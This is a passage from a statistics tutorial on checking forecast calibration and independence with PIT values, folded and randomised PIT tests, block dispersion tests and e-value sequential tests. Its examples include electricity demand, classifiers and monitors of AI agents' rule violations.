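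$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{y}{0.5}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{y}{1.5}\right)$$

The PIT values are uniform overall because the mixture is the long-run distribution of outcomes. They also have zero autocorrelation. Outcomes are equally likely to fall above or below the mean in both kinds of block, so the average PIT value is 0.5 in each, and the next value is as likely to be above 0.5 as below it, whatever the last value was.

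The folded values v = |2u − 1| behave differently. For this forecast, v is the average of the probability that a new easy outcome would be smaller in absolute value than y and the probability that a new hard outcome would be. If y comes from an easy block, the first probability averages 0.5, because two draws from the same distribution are equally likely to be the smaller. The average of the second is then the chance that a hard outcome is smaller in absolute value than an easy one.

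To find that chance, plot two independent standard normal draws as a point in the plane. Its direction is equally likely to be any angle. The hard outcome is the smaller one when its draw is less than a third of the size of the other, which means that the direction lies within arctan(1/3) ≈ 18.4° of one axis, on either side and at either end. Those four wedges cover 73.7° out of 360°, a probability of 0.205. The average folded values are therefore

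$$\text{easy: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.205) = 0.352, \qquad \text{hard: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.795 + 0.5) = 0.648$$

Each block average is 0.148 from the overall mean of 0.5, so the variance of the block averages is 0.148² ≈ 0.0218. A uniform quantity has a total variance of 1/12 ≈ 0.0833. The ratio, 0.261, is the correlation between two cases in blocks of the same kind, and the correlation is −0.261 for cases in blocks of different kinds. Of all neighbouring pairs, 98% share a block and 2% cross a boundary, so the lag-one autocorrelation is 0.261 × (0.98 − 0.02) ≈ 0.25. If the values were independent, the standard error for 1,000 cases would be 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03, so the observed autocorrelation would typically be about eight standard errors from zero.

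### Why two common tests miss it

A plot of autocorrelations at 200 lags will have about ten outside their 95% bands by chance, so an analyst who wants one verdict has to combine them. The Ljung–Box test adds up the squared autocorrelations ρ̂_k at the first L lags:

$$Q = N(N+2)\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{N-k}$$

For independent values and L = 4, the 5% critical value is 9.49. The same test works on raw, folded or squared PIT values, and the choice determines which kinds of dependence it can detect.

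Berkowitz's test begins by turning each PIT value into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, n_t = Φ⁻¹(u_t). Independent uniform PIT values become independent standard normal ones. The test then fits the equation

$$n_t - \mu = \rho\,(n_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

where ε_t has variance σ², and checks three restrictions together: μ = 0, ρ = 0 and σ² = 1. The limit is 7.81. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, cite Berkowitz's finding that tests on these transformed values are more powerful in small samples than tests on the PIT values themselves. For a forecaster who is biased, or whose spread is wrong on average, that is a good reason to use them.

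In the two-volatility example, all three restrictions hold exactly. The transformed values are standard normal overall, with mean 0 and variance 1, and their autocorrelation is zero. Their standard deviation is about 0.58 in easy blocks and 1.29 in hard ones, but the test estimates a single variance for the whole stream. The table shows the typical result of each test on 1,000 cases.

| Test | Typical statistic | 5% limit | Share of streams rejected |
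|---|---|---|---|
| Ljung–Box on raw PIT values, four lags | 5 | 9.49 | About 10% |
| Berkowitz | 3 | 7.81 | About 7% |
| Christoffersen on misses of the 90% interval | 10 | 3.84 | About 85% |
| Ljung–Box on folded PIT values, four lags | 225 | 9.49 | Practically all |
| Ljung–Box on squared deviations, four lags | 290 | 9.49 | Practically all |

More data would not help the first two tests. They reject slightly more than 5% of the time because changing spread makes the sample autocorrelations a little more variable, but their rejection rate doesn't rise as the stream gets longer.

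The reason is that both tests depend on the direction of deviations from 0.5. Four successive PIT values in a hard block might be 0.96, 0.05, 0.91 and 0.08, and four in an easy block 0.45, 0.58, 0.38 and 0.55. After a high value in the hard block, the next may also be extreme, but it could be either high or low. When the test multiplies neighbouring deviations, positive and negative products cancel. Folding turns the hard values into 0.92, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.84, and the easy ones into 0.10, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.10, so the hard block now has only large values and the easy block only small ones. Squaring the deviations also removes their sign and gives more weight to extreme values, which here raises the lag-one autocorrelation from 0.25 to 0.28.

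A folded test has the opposite weakness. If a forecast is too high by a fixed amount in one block and too low by the same amount in the next, outcomes may be equally far from the centre in both blocks, and the pattern shows only in the raw values. It therefore makes sense to run Ljung–Box on both the raw and folded values, each at the 2.5% level to keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5%. Rossi and Sekhposyan tested raw and squared values this way for a large set of economic models. They found more dependence for inflation than for output growth, particularly in the squares, which testing only the raw values would have missed.

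De Raaij and Raunig proved in general that if a forecaster gets the changing mean right but always issues a normal distribution with the long-run standard deviation, the transformed values used in Berkowitz's test are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, however much the true spread varies. They also simulated GARCH series with 10,000 repetitions. With weights of 0.06 on the last squared outcome and 0.90 on the last variance, the test rejected this faulty forecast in 3.3% of samples of 200 and 5.6% of samples of 1,500, about as often as it would reject a perfect one. A test that also regressed squared values on their own past rejected the faulty forecast in 22% of the smaller samples and 89% of the larger ones.

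Neither test did well when the weights were 0.01 and 0.98. The test with squared values rejected independence in only 14% of samples of size 1,500, because the last outcome barely affected the next variance and so left little dependence to detect.

De Raaij and Raunig recommend adding a test of normality, which caught the faulty forecasts in at least 84% of samples. That worked because the simulated outcomes had heavier tails than the forecasts. It would not help in the two-volatility example, where the transformed values are exactly normal overall. Returns on the German DAX share index come close to this situation. For the years 1991 to 1996, de Raaij and Raunig fitted a t-distribution whose spread never changed. The transformed values passed the normality test with a p-value of 0.98, and their lag-one coefficient was 0.006. But a test on the squares rejected independence with a p-value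 below 0.001. (Berkowitz's joint test did reject this forecast, but apparently because its spread was wrong on average.)

*Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests* reaches a similar conclusion after examining three cases in which such tests miss incorrect forecasts, and recommends using them only alongside other diagnostics. *A Likelihood Ratio and Markov Chain-Based Method to Evaluate Density Forecasting* (2019) instead drops the assumption about the form of the dependence by using a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each state depends on the one before. It can represent a tendency for values near 0 and values near 1 to follow each other, which a single correlation coefficient cannot.

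### How large a change in difficulty the test can find

Few real streams have a threefold change in spread. For blocks of 50, the derivation above gives the lag-one autocorrelation of folded values for any ratio between the hard and easy standard deviations. The last column shows roughly how many cases a test at lag one needs for an 80% chance of rejecting independence at the 5% level.

| Hard standard deviation divided by easy | Lag-one autocorrelation | Cases needed |
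|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 540 |
| 1.5 | 0.045 | 3,800 |

Combining several lags helps when difficulty changes slowly. With four lags, the last figure falls to about 1,600. The stream must also contain both easy and hard blocks, because a month of uniformly hard cases has no change in difficulty to detect.

The autocorrelation also depends on block length. With two cases per block, half of all neighbouring pairs share a block and half don't, so the lag-one autocorrelation is exactly zero. At lag two, every pair has one easy and one hard case, and with a threefold change in spread the autocorrelation is −0.26. An operator who knows of a daily or weekly rhythm should therefore test the lags that match it.

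### What the dependence costs

A significant autocorrelation shows that the forecasts could be better, but not by how much. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, set out a useful way to measure this with the log score, the logarithm of the density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. Compared with the true density g_t, a forecast f_t loses on average

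$$E\bigl[\ln g_t(y_t) - \ln f_t(y_t)\bigr]$$

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth. The density of the PIT value at time t, given the information available beforehand, is π_t(u_t) = g_t(y_t)/f_t(y_t). Taking logarithms shows that ln π_t(u_t) is exactly the difference inside the brackets. The expected loss is therefore

$$\int_0^1 \pi_t(u)\,\ln \pi_t(u)\,du$$

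This is the divergence of the PIT distribution from uniform, and it is zero only if π_t is flat. The identity dates back at least to Mitchell and Hall (2005), who used the same divergence in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC* and noted its equivalence with Berkowitz's test. But Berkowitz's test can measure only the part of the divergence that its equation can represent, which is zero in the two-volatility example.

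The subscript t is essential because the loss depends on the PIT distribution at each moment, not on the pooled histogram. In the example, the conditional distribution has a hump in easy blocks and a U shape in hard ones. Compared with a forecaster who knows whether a block is easy or hard, the expected loss is about 0.23 per case in easy blocks and 0.14 in hard ones, or 0.19 on average. The informed forecaster would therefore give a typical outcome about 20% more density. The pooled histogram is flat, so a loss calculated from it would be zero.

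### Fixed and time-varying recalibration

Recalibration replaces a forecast F_t(y) with τ(F_t(y)), where τ is an increasing curve from 0 to 1, so the PIT value u_t becomes τ(u_t). If past PIT values cluster in the middle, the curve is steepest there and moves forecast probability towards the centre. The expected gain in log score is the divergence of the PIT distribution from uniform minus its divergence from the distribution that τ represents. This gain is largest when τ is the cumulative distribution of the PIT value at time t.

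A fixed curve can fit only the average of those distributions. This is enough to flatten the histogram, which shows only that average. In the two-volatility example, the average is already uniform, so the fitted curve is a straight line and the forecasts don't change. A fixed curve can't restore independence in other streams either. It is strictly increasing, so u can be recovered from τ(u), and any information yesterday's PIT value contained about today's remains after the correction.

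Wu and Griffin compared fixed and time-varying corrections on forecasts that combine several models. They used two families of curve, a simple one with two parameters and a more flexible spline. For each family, they fitted a fixed curve, which they refitted from time to time on all past data, and two adaptive curves. The first adaptive curve changes after each new PIT value. The second also uses a neural network that takes the shape of the current forecast as input before the outcome is known.

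In one simulation, the combined forecast switched between being too wide and too narrow. The errors partly cancelled, so the histogram looked nearly flat, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected uniformity in all ten runs. The fixed curves gained 0.02 to 0.04 in log score per period, while the adaptive ones gained 0.11 to 0.14. When the error was constant, the fixed curves were better by about 0.02 per period because the adaptive ones kept adjusting to noise.

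The first application covered monthly returns on nine currencies against the US dollar, using data from June 1990 to July 2020 and a combination of 32 models. Wu and Griffin applied six tests. Four concern uniformity or shape: Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Anderson–Darling, chi-squared and Doornik–Hansen, which checks the skewness and kurtosis of the transformed values. The other two are Ljung–Box, applied to the raw PIT values at lags one to four, and Berkowitz. The table gives the number of tests that did not reject at the 5% level.

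| Currency | Before | Fixed simple curve | Fixed spline | Four adaptive corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Canadian dollar | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5–6 |
| Euro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Japanese yen | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New Zealand dollar | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Norwegian krone | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Swedish krona | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Swiss franc | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4–5 |
| Pound sterling | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4–5 |

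The original forecasts had little wrong with them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of the nine, and only the yen improved greatly. No correction raised the log score significantly for any currency, and some reduced it. The fixed spline lowered it by about 0.04 per month for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar. A different method of combining the same models gave intervals that were too wide. The adaptive simple curves improved those forecasts, with significant gains of up to 0.05 per month for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen.

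The result was clearer for US inflation. Wu and Griffin combined four models of quarterly inflation from 1961 to 2014, using 12 settings for how quickly past performance loses weight in the combination. The combined forecasts tended to be too high. The table shows the number of settings at which each test did not reject.

| Test | Before | After each of the six corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
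| Anderson–Darling | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chi-squared | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Doornik–Hansen | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ljung–Box on raw PIT values | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Berkowitz | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Every correction, fixed or adaptive, restored uniformity, but none removed the dependence. An analyst using only Berkowitz's test would have judged the corrected forecasts sound. Wu and Griffin suggest that the two tests disagree because Berkowitz's test covers only first-order dependence, while their Ljung–Box test covered four lags. They did not test folded or squared values, so their results do not show whether the spread of the inflation forecasts followed changes in difficulty.

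The adaptive corrections can in principle remove dependence, because they change with the stream, but Wu and Griffin did not design them to do so. In some simulations they made dependence worse. In one simulation, where the level of the series switched at random, the original forecasts passed the Ljung–Box test at 7.1 of the 12 settings on average, but passed at none after correction by the adaptive simple curves. A curve that follows recent PIT values can carry their random fluctuations into the next forecasts. Wu and Griffin propose giving the neural network recent PIT values as inputs, so that the correction can respond to dependence directly.

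## Yes-or-no outcomes from classifiers and monitors

Electricity demand can take any value in a range, but a classifier's label is either right or wrong, and an agent's action either breaks a rule or doesn't. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the stated probability that it happens. The forecast's cumulative distribution F jumps from 0 to 1 − p at y = 0 and from 1 − p to 1 at y = 1, so u = F(y) can only be 1 − p or 1. For the classifier that always gives 80%, u is 0.2 for every wrong answer and 1 for every right answer. Any test of uniformity will reject those values, even if the 80% is exactly right for every case.

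### The randomised PIT

The usual remedy is to place each outcome at a random height within its jump. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, define the PIT value for any forecast as

$$u = F(y^-) + v\,\bigl[F(y) - F(y^-)\bigr]$$

where F(y⁻) is the forecast probability of an outcome strictly below y, and v is a fresh random draw between 0 and 1 for each case. With a continuous forecast the bracket is zero and the formula gives the ordinary PIT value. With a yes-or-no outcome it becomes

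$$u = \begin{cases} v(1-p) & \text{if the event does not happen} \\ (1-p) + vp & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

If p = 0.8 and the draw is v = 0.3, a wrong answer gets the value 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and a right one gets 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44.

If the stated probability p is correct, u falls between 0 and 1 − p with probability 1 − p, spread evenly over that interval, so its density there is (1 − p)/(1 − p) = 1. It falls between 1 − p and 1 with probability p, also spread evenly, so its density there is p/p = 1. The density is therefore 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, which means u is uniform. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) extends the independence theorem to these values. If each p is the true probability given the forecaster's information and all earlier outcomes, the randomised PIT values are independent as well as uniform.

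### What uniformity checks for a yes-or-no outcome

Suppose the event really happens with probability q. Strähl and Ziegel derive the density of u in that case:

$$\text{height} = \begin{cases} (1-q)/(1-p) & \text{for } u < 1-p \\ q/p & \text{for } u \ge 1-p \end{cases}$$

In the easy blocks of the 80% classifier, where q = 0.95, the histogram's height is 0.25 below 0.2 and about 1.19 above it. In the hard blocks, where q = 0.65, the height is 1.75 below 0.2 and about 0.81 above it. Because the two kinds of block are equally common, the heights average to exactly 1 on each side of 0.2. With a constant p, the pooled histogram has a single step, whose size depends only on the overall frequency of the event. A uniformity test on this stream therefore checks only whether about 800 answers in 1,000 are right, and it is less precise than a simple count because the random draws add noise.

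The test checks more when the stated probability varies. Each stated probability p produces a step in the histogram at 1 − p. The size of the step is the share of cases given that probability times (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), where q is the frequency of the event among those cases. Steps at different places can't cancel, so the histogram is flat only if q equals p for every stated probability. The earlier example with an ECE of 8 points had 60 cases at 90% confidence, of which 80% were right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 65% were right. Its histogram would have a height of 1.55 up to 0.1, 0.88 from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.97 above 0.4.

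Gneiting and Ranjan proved this equivalence between a flat histogram and calibration at every level. The equivalence fails for outcomes with three or more values, where faults in different forecasts can cancel out, as they can for continuous outcomes. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, show that several other definitions of calibration also coincide when there are only two outcomes. One of them, double PIT calibration, needs no random draws because it compares the staircase values F(y) with the distribution they should have. But none of these definitions depends on the order of the cases, so the 80% classifier satisfies them all.

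### What the random draws cost

The order of the cases does reveal the fault, but the random draws hide part of it. To see how much, average u over the draw v. If the event doesn't happen, the average is (1 − p)/2. If it does, the average is (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2, which is exactly 1/2 higher. So for any p,

$$E[u \mid y] - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12\,(y - p)$$

The draws for different cases are independent, so with a constant p the covariance between two PIT values is a quarter of the covariance between the two outcomes. Suppose the average frequency equals p. The outcomes then have variance p(1 − p), while the PIT values are uniform and have variance 1/12. Dividing each covariance by the matching variance gives

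$$\rho_u = \frac{\tfrac14\,\rho_y\,p(1-p)}{1/12} = 3p(1-p)\,\rho_y$$

where ρ_y is the autocorrelation of the outcomes and ρ_u that of the PIT values. The factor is never more than 0.75. To make up for a factor c, a test needs about 1/c² times as many cases.

| Stated probability | Autocorrelation that survives | Cases needed, compared with testing the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 1.8 times |
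| 80% or 20% | 48% | 4.3 times |
| 90% or 10% | 27% | 14 times |
| 95% or 5% | 14% | 49 times |
| 99% or 1% | 3% | 1,100 times |

For the 80% classifier, the outcomes have a lag-one autocorrelation of about 0.135. Over 1,000 cases, that is 4.3 standard errors from zero, and a test at the 5% level would detect it in about 99% of such streams. The randomised PIT values have an autocorrelation of about 0.065, or 2.1 standard errors, so the same test would miss it in nearly half of the streams.

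The result also depends on random draws that are unrelated to the classifier. Repeating the draws with the same 1,000 outcomes typically moves the autocorrelation by about 0.9 standard errors, so one analyst could report 2.9 standard errors and another 1.2 from the same log.

Folding was essential for the demand forecaster, but it makes matters worse for a classifier. When a classifier's cases become harder or easier, how often it is right changes, and so do the raw values. At p = 0.8, the folded values keep only 27% of the autocorrelation, compared with 48% for the raw values. At p = 0.5, they keep none of it, because right and wrong answers then have the same distribution of folded values.

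Kheifets and Velasco (2017), in *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models*, measured how much less often a test detects faulty models when it uses random draws. They simulated monthly interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve in four categories, from a large cut to a large rise, with each decision depending on the one before. They then tested models that ignored this dependence. With 200 months of data, a test based on one set of random draws rejected the faulty models in 23% to 42% of samples, while a version without random draws rejected them in 96% to 99.5%. On the real decisions from 1990 to 2006, the version without draws gave p-values of 0.001 for all eight models they tried, while the version with draws gave p-values between 0.11 and 0.50.

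The loss isn't always so large. *On testing for independence between generalized error models of several time series* (2024) tested for dependence between different series, one of which was discrete, and found the loss of power "not substantial". That may be because only one series in each comparison contained random draws. For a yes-or-no series paired with a continuous one, the factor is the square root of 3p(1 − p), which is 0.69 at p = 0.8.

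*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tested a monitor that looks for changes in the distribution of PIT values, but only on a stream of continuous outcomes, so the reported detection rates may not carry over to a classifier.

### Tests that need no random draws

An analyst can reduce the noise by making many sets of draws and averaging over them. In the simulations by Kheifets and Velasco, 25 sets were enough to raise the rejection rate to between 92% and 99%. With endlessly many sets, all that remains of a PIT value is (y − p)/2, the difference between the outcome and the stated probability, so it is simpler to start from that difference. Dividing it by its standard deviation gives the standardised residual

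$$r = \frac{y - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

If every p is correct given the past, the residuals have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. At p = 0.8, a right answer gives r = 0.5 and a wrong one r = −2. The residuals of the 80% classifier average +0.375 in easy blocks and −0.375 in hard ones. Their lag-one autocorrelation is 0.135, so no part of the signal is lost. (Subtracting the overall mean of the residuals first keeps steady overconfidence from looking like dependence.)

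Residuals also distinguish the 80% classifier from one that gives 95% and 65% in the right blocks. Both classifiers can get the same answers right and wrong, so their raw outcomes have the same autocorrelation, 0.135. But the second classifier's residuals average zero in every block, and their autocorrelation is zero.

Christoffersen's transition test, described earlier for interval forecasts, can be applied to errors instead of misses. Over 1,000 cases, the 80% classifier makes about 200 errors. Typically about 62 of them come directly after another error, compared with 40 if errors were independent. The chance of an error is 31% after an error and 17% after a right answer. The test statistic is about 17, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. *Backtesting Value‐at‐Risk* points out that the test has a closed formula and is easy to carry out, and extends it to dependence on more than one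 earlier case.

However, the transition test assumes that every case has the same stated probability. It would give the same statistic of 17 for the classifier whose confidence correctly follows difficulty, because that classifier's errors also cluster. The test is therefore suitable for a system with constant confidence, or for cases within a narrow band of confidence. For other streams, the residuals are safer.

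Sequential tests update their evidence after every outcome. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) presents one for yes-or-no outcomes, built from e-values, which are measures of evidence that stay valid whenever they are checked. The test estimates a rising curve that relates the stated probability to the frequency of the event, and bets against the forecaster wherever the two differ. It needs no random draws and can detect essentially any fault in that curve. But for a classifier that always gives 80%, the curve is a single point, which lies at 80% in the long run. A sequential test for changing difficulty therefore has to bet on something else that changes, such as the share of recent answers that were right.

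### Grouping cases into blocks

Lag-one tests use only pairs of neighbouring cases. A block of 50 cases contains 49 neighbouring pairs but 1,225 pairs in all, and if difficulty is constant within the block, every pair provides the same amount of evidence. Counting the correct answers in each block uses every pair.

If every case really had an 80% chance of being classified correctly, the number of right answers in a block of 50 would average 40, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8. The 80% classifier instead averages 47.5 right answers in easy blocks and 32.5 in hard ones. Each block's count has a PIT value, calculated from the forecast distribution for the number of right answers. A count of 47 gives a PIT value above 0.99, and a count of 32 gives one below 0.01. About 99% of easy blocks have PIT values above 0.9, and about 87% of hard blocks have values below 0.1.

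Grouping the cases into blocks makes the dependence between them show up as non-uniform PIT values. The 1,000 single cases have uniform PIT values, but the 20 block values pile up at both ends, in the U shape produced by forecasts that are too narrow. Even with only 20 values, the largest gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is about 0.43, above the 5% critical value of 0.30. The block values still need a random draw, but it has little effect because no single count has a forecast probability above 14%. The draws account for only about 1% of the variance of the block PIT values, compared with 52% for single cases.

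A dispersion test makes the same check without any draws. For each block, it squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the forecast variance, then adds up the results across blocks. If the forecasts are right, the total should be close to the number of blocks. When the stated probability varies from case to case, a block's expected count is the sum of its stated probabilities p, and its variance is the sum of p(1 − p).

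How well either test works depends on where the blocks begin and end. The table shows typical results of the dispersion test for the 80% classifier, where case difficulty changes every 50 cases.

| Blocks used in the test | Number of blocks | Typical total | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases, starting with a change in difficulty | 100 | 227 | 124 |
| 10 cases, starting 5 cases later | 99 | 198 | 123 |
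| 50 cases, starting with a change in difficulty | 20 | 158 | 31 |
| 50 cases, starting 10 cases later | 19 | 64 | 30 |
| 50 cases, starting 25 cases later | 19 | 16 | 30 |
| 100 cases | 10 | 9 | 18 |

Blocks that match the changes in difficulty give by far the clearest result. If they start 25 cases late, each contains 25 easy and 25 hard cases and has an expected count of 40. Blocks of 100 contain equal numbers of both wherever they start. The counts in these two rows vary slightly less than the forecast implies, so the classifier looks better than it should.

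Short blocks reduce the test's power somewhat, but they make the result depend much less on where the blocks start. An operator who doesn't know how long the hard spells last should therefore use blocks clearly shorter than the shortest spell that would matter. Grouping cases by day, shift or batch of documents is often better than using a fixed number of cases, because difficulty is likely to change at those boundaries. The operator should choose the grouping before looking at the outcomes, because trying many groupings and picking the most striking would raise the false-alarm rate.

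### Rare events

Monitors usually look for rare events. Suppose a monitor gives every action of an AI agent a 1% probability of breaking a rule, while the true rate alternates between 0.5% and 1.5% in blocks of 50 actions. The monitor's estimate matches the average rate, but the risk is three times as high in some blocks as in others.

The outcomes then have a lag-one autocorrelation of only 0.0024. A test on the residuals would need about 1.3 million actions for an 80% chance of detecting it. A test on the randomised PIT would need about 1.5 billion, because the PIT keeps only 3% of the autocorrelation. No violation occurs 99% of the time, and the PIT value is then a random number between 0 and 0.99 that contains almost no information about the monitor.

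Grouping actions into blocks greatly reduces the number needed. A dispersion test that compares the number of violations in each block with the average per block would need about 50,000 actions, if the blocks match the changes in risk. Those actions would still have to include about 500 violations, and all these figures assume that reviewers label every action. An operator who sees five violations a month can't expect to detect a threefold change in risk this way within a few years.

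Rare events also make the usual limits for the residual test unreliable. At p = 0.01, a violation has a residual of about 9.95 and every other action has one of about −0.10. Two violations in a row add 9.95² ≈ 99 to the sum of products of consecutive residuals. In a stream of 1,000 actions with ten violations, one such pair puts the autocorrelation about 2.9 standard errors above zero. At least one pair occurs by chance in about 9% of these streams, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 9%.

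The analyst can solve this problem by simulating thousands of sets of outcomes from the stated probabilities, calculating the autocorrelation of each, and choosing the limit so that the most extreme 5% of these values fall beyond it. If the stated probabilities depend on earlier outcomes, the analyst also has to rerun the monitor on each simulated set.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, shows what grouping can achieve when events are rare but still numerous. Xu studied models that predict which borrowers will pay off their mortgages early. About 1.5% do so in an average month, or roughly 300 in each monthly set of 20,000 loans. Xu split each month's results into how many loans were repaid early and, given that number, which ones. The first part shows whether the general level of the predictions is right. The second depends only on how strongly the model's scores relate to the outcomes,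 because fixing the number removes the level from the calculation.

Xu applied this to data from January 2016 to August 2025, using one model retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. The monitor for the level gave its first alarm in January 2018 for both models. Because this monitor tolerates small drifts, such as a rise from 1.5% to about 1.66%, the departures were larger than that. A monitor for scores that had become too weakly related to outcomes gave no alarm for either model. A more sensitive rule, which tests for any change in that relationship, signalled a weakening for the frozen model in April 2018 and a strengthening for the retrained one in August 2019.

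The distinction affects which repair is needed. When refinancing becomes cheap, early repayments can rise across all loans while the model still ranks borrowers as well as before. The operator then needs to adjust only the general level of the predictions. A block count alone can't show whether the ranking is still as good.

### Classifiers with several classes

The insurer's classifier chooses among several types of claim, so its outcome isn't yes or no. The simplest way to make it yes or no is to test only whether the top answer was right, with the stated confidence as p. All the methods above then apply. Most work on calibration in machine learning does this, and Resin and colleagues call the corresponding property confidence calibration.

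This discards everything the system stated about the other classes. Resin and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster always assigns three classes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, while the true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The top answer is right 40% of the time, as stated, yet the second class is more common than the one the forecaster prefers. Resin and colleagues suggest also checking that each class occurs as often as forecast overall, and that whichever class the system names is the most common one among the cases where it gives that answer. A table of predicted against actual classes is enough for the last check.

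Changes over time can be hidden in the same way. Suppose the insurer's classifier gives a large group of claims 80% for motor, 10% for fire and 10% for theft. It is right 80% of the time throughout, but in one block of 50 claims all its errors are fire claims, and in the next they are all theft claims. Right and wrong answers are still independent from one claim to the next. But if the insurer sends doubtful claims to the specialist for the second most likely type, that specialist will be the wrong one for long stretches.

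Testing each class separately would reveal the pattern. For fire, the event is "this is a fire claim" and p is 0.1, while the true frequency alternates between 20% and 0%. The residuals have a lag-one autocorrelation of about 0.107, or 3.4 standard errors over 1,000 cases. With three classes, the analyst needs a stricter limit for each test, about 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.96, to keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5%.

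Numbering the classes and calculating one randomised PIT value per case is not a reliable way to avoid the extra tests, because the classes have no natural order and the result can change with the numbering. With motor, fire and theft in that order, the average PIT value is 0.02 higher in blocks where the errors are theft claims than in blocks where they are fire claims. If motor comes between the other two, the difference is 0.18. The autocorrelation grows with the square of the difference, so it is 81 times as large.

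## Testing continuously while a system is deployed

The tests described so far assume that the analyst fixes the number of cases in advance and tests once. The operator of a live system looks at the results every day and wants to act as soon as something goes wrong. Suppose the operator runs a 5% test on each day's cases. If the system is faultless and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks and 99% after three months.

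Testing the whole record to date is less wasteful, and false alarms build up more slowly, though they still build up, because successive tests share most of their data. For a statistic that follows a standard bell curve, with the usual limit of 1.96, the chance of crossing the limit at least once is about 14% after 5 equally spaced tests, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50. It eventually approaches 100%, because the standardised total of n independent cases keeps making swings of about √(2 ln ln n), which grows extremely slowly but eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

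*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the problem on language models that grade the output of other AI systems. Li had a grader regrade items from a fixed set with human labels to check whether the grader itself had changed. A common practice is to compare the latest grades with a baseline every time a new grade arrives, using a 5% test on a rolling window. When nothing had changed, this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. A test built from e-values, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, raised a false alarm in 3% of streams.

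### Fair bets and Ville's inequality

An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It is easiest to understand as the amount returned on a one-unit bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large return is evidence against the hypothesis.

For PIT values the hypothesis is uniformity, and any non-negative curve f with a total area of 1 between 0 and 1 gives a fair payoff:

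$$E = f(u), \qquad \int_0^1 f(u)\,du = 1$$

Suppose a sceptic thinks that the demand forecaster's distributions are too narrow. The sceptic chooses a bet that pays 1.5 per unit staked if the PIT value is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and 0.5 otherwise. If PIT values are uniform, each result has a 50% chance, so the expected payoff is 1. The sceptic starts with one unit and stakes everything each day, so the payoffs multiply.

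| Day | PIT value | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.691 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tuesday | 0.067 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 0.977 | 1.5 | 1.125 |

After three days the sceptic has gained very little, as expected from so little data. Eight extreme days in a row from the start would have given the sceptic 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6.

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, says how much wealth is convincing. If the hypothesis is true, then

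$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

For α = 5% the threshold is 20. Suppose the sceptic stops as soon as wealth reaches 20, and that this happens with probability q. The expected final wealth is then at least 20q. No stopping rule can turn a series of fair bets into an average profit, so 20q ≤ 1 and q ≤ 5%. This holds for any number of cases and however often anyone looks, provided the sceptic chooses each bet before seeing the outcome and the bet is fair given everything that has happened up to then. The rejection stands even if wealth later falls below 20.

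If the forecaster is right, the sceptic's wealth typically shrinks, although a few very lucky runs keep its expected value at 1. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.75, so a hundred days split evenly between wins and losses would leave the sceptic with less than a millionth of a unit.

How fast wealth grows against a wrong forecaster depends on the bet. If the forecaster states a standard deviation of 20 MW when the truth is 30 MW, about 65% of PIT values fall in the outer half of the scale, so the logarithm of wealth rises by 0.024 per day on average and takes about 125 days to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0. The best possible bet pays the true density of the PIT value. Under that bet, log wealth grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous discussion of recalibration, which is 0.22 per day, and reaches ln 20 in about 14 days.

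### Choosing the bets from past PIT values

Nobody knows the true density in advance, so Arnold and colleagues estimate it as the stream goes on. Their main method uses the beta family of curves:

$$f(u) = \frac{u^{a-1}(1-u)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}$$

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the area 1. With a = b = 1 the curve is flat. It is U-shaped if both numbers are below 1, has a hump if both are above 1, and slopes if one is 1 and the other isn't. The procedure is:

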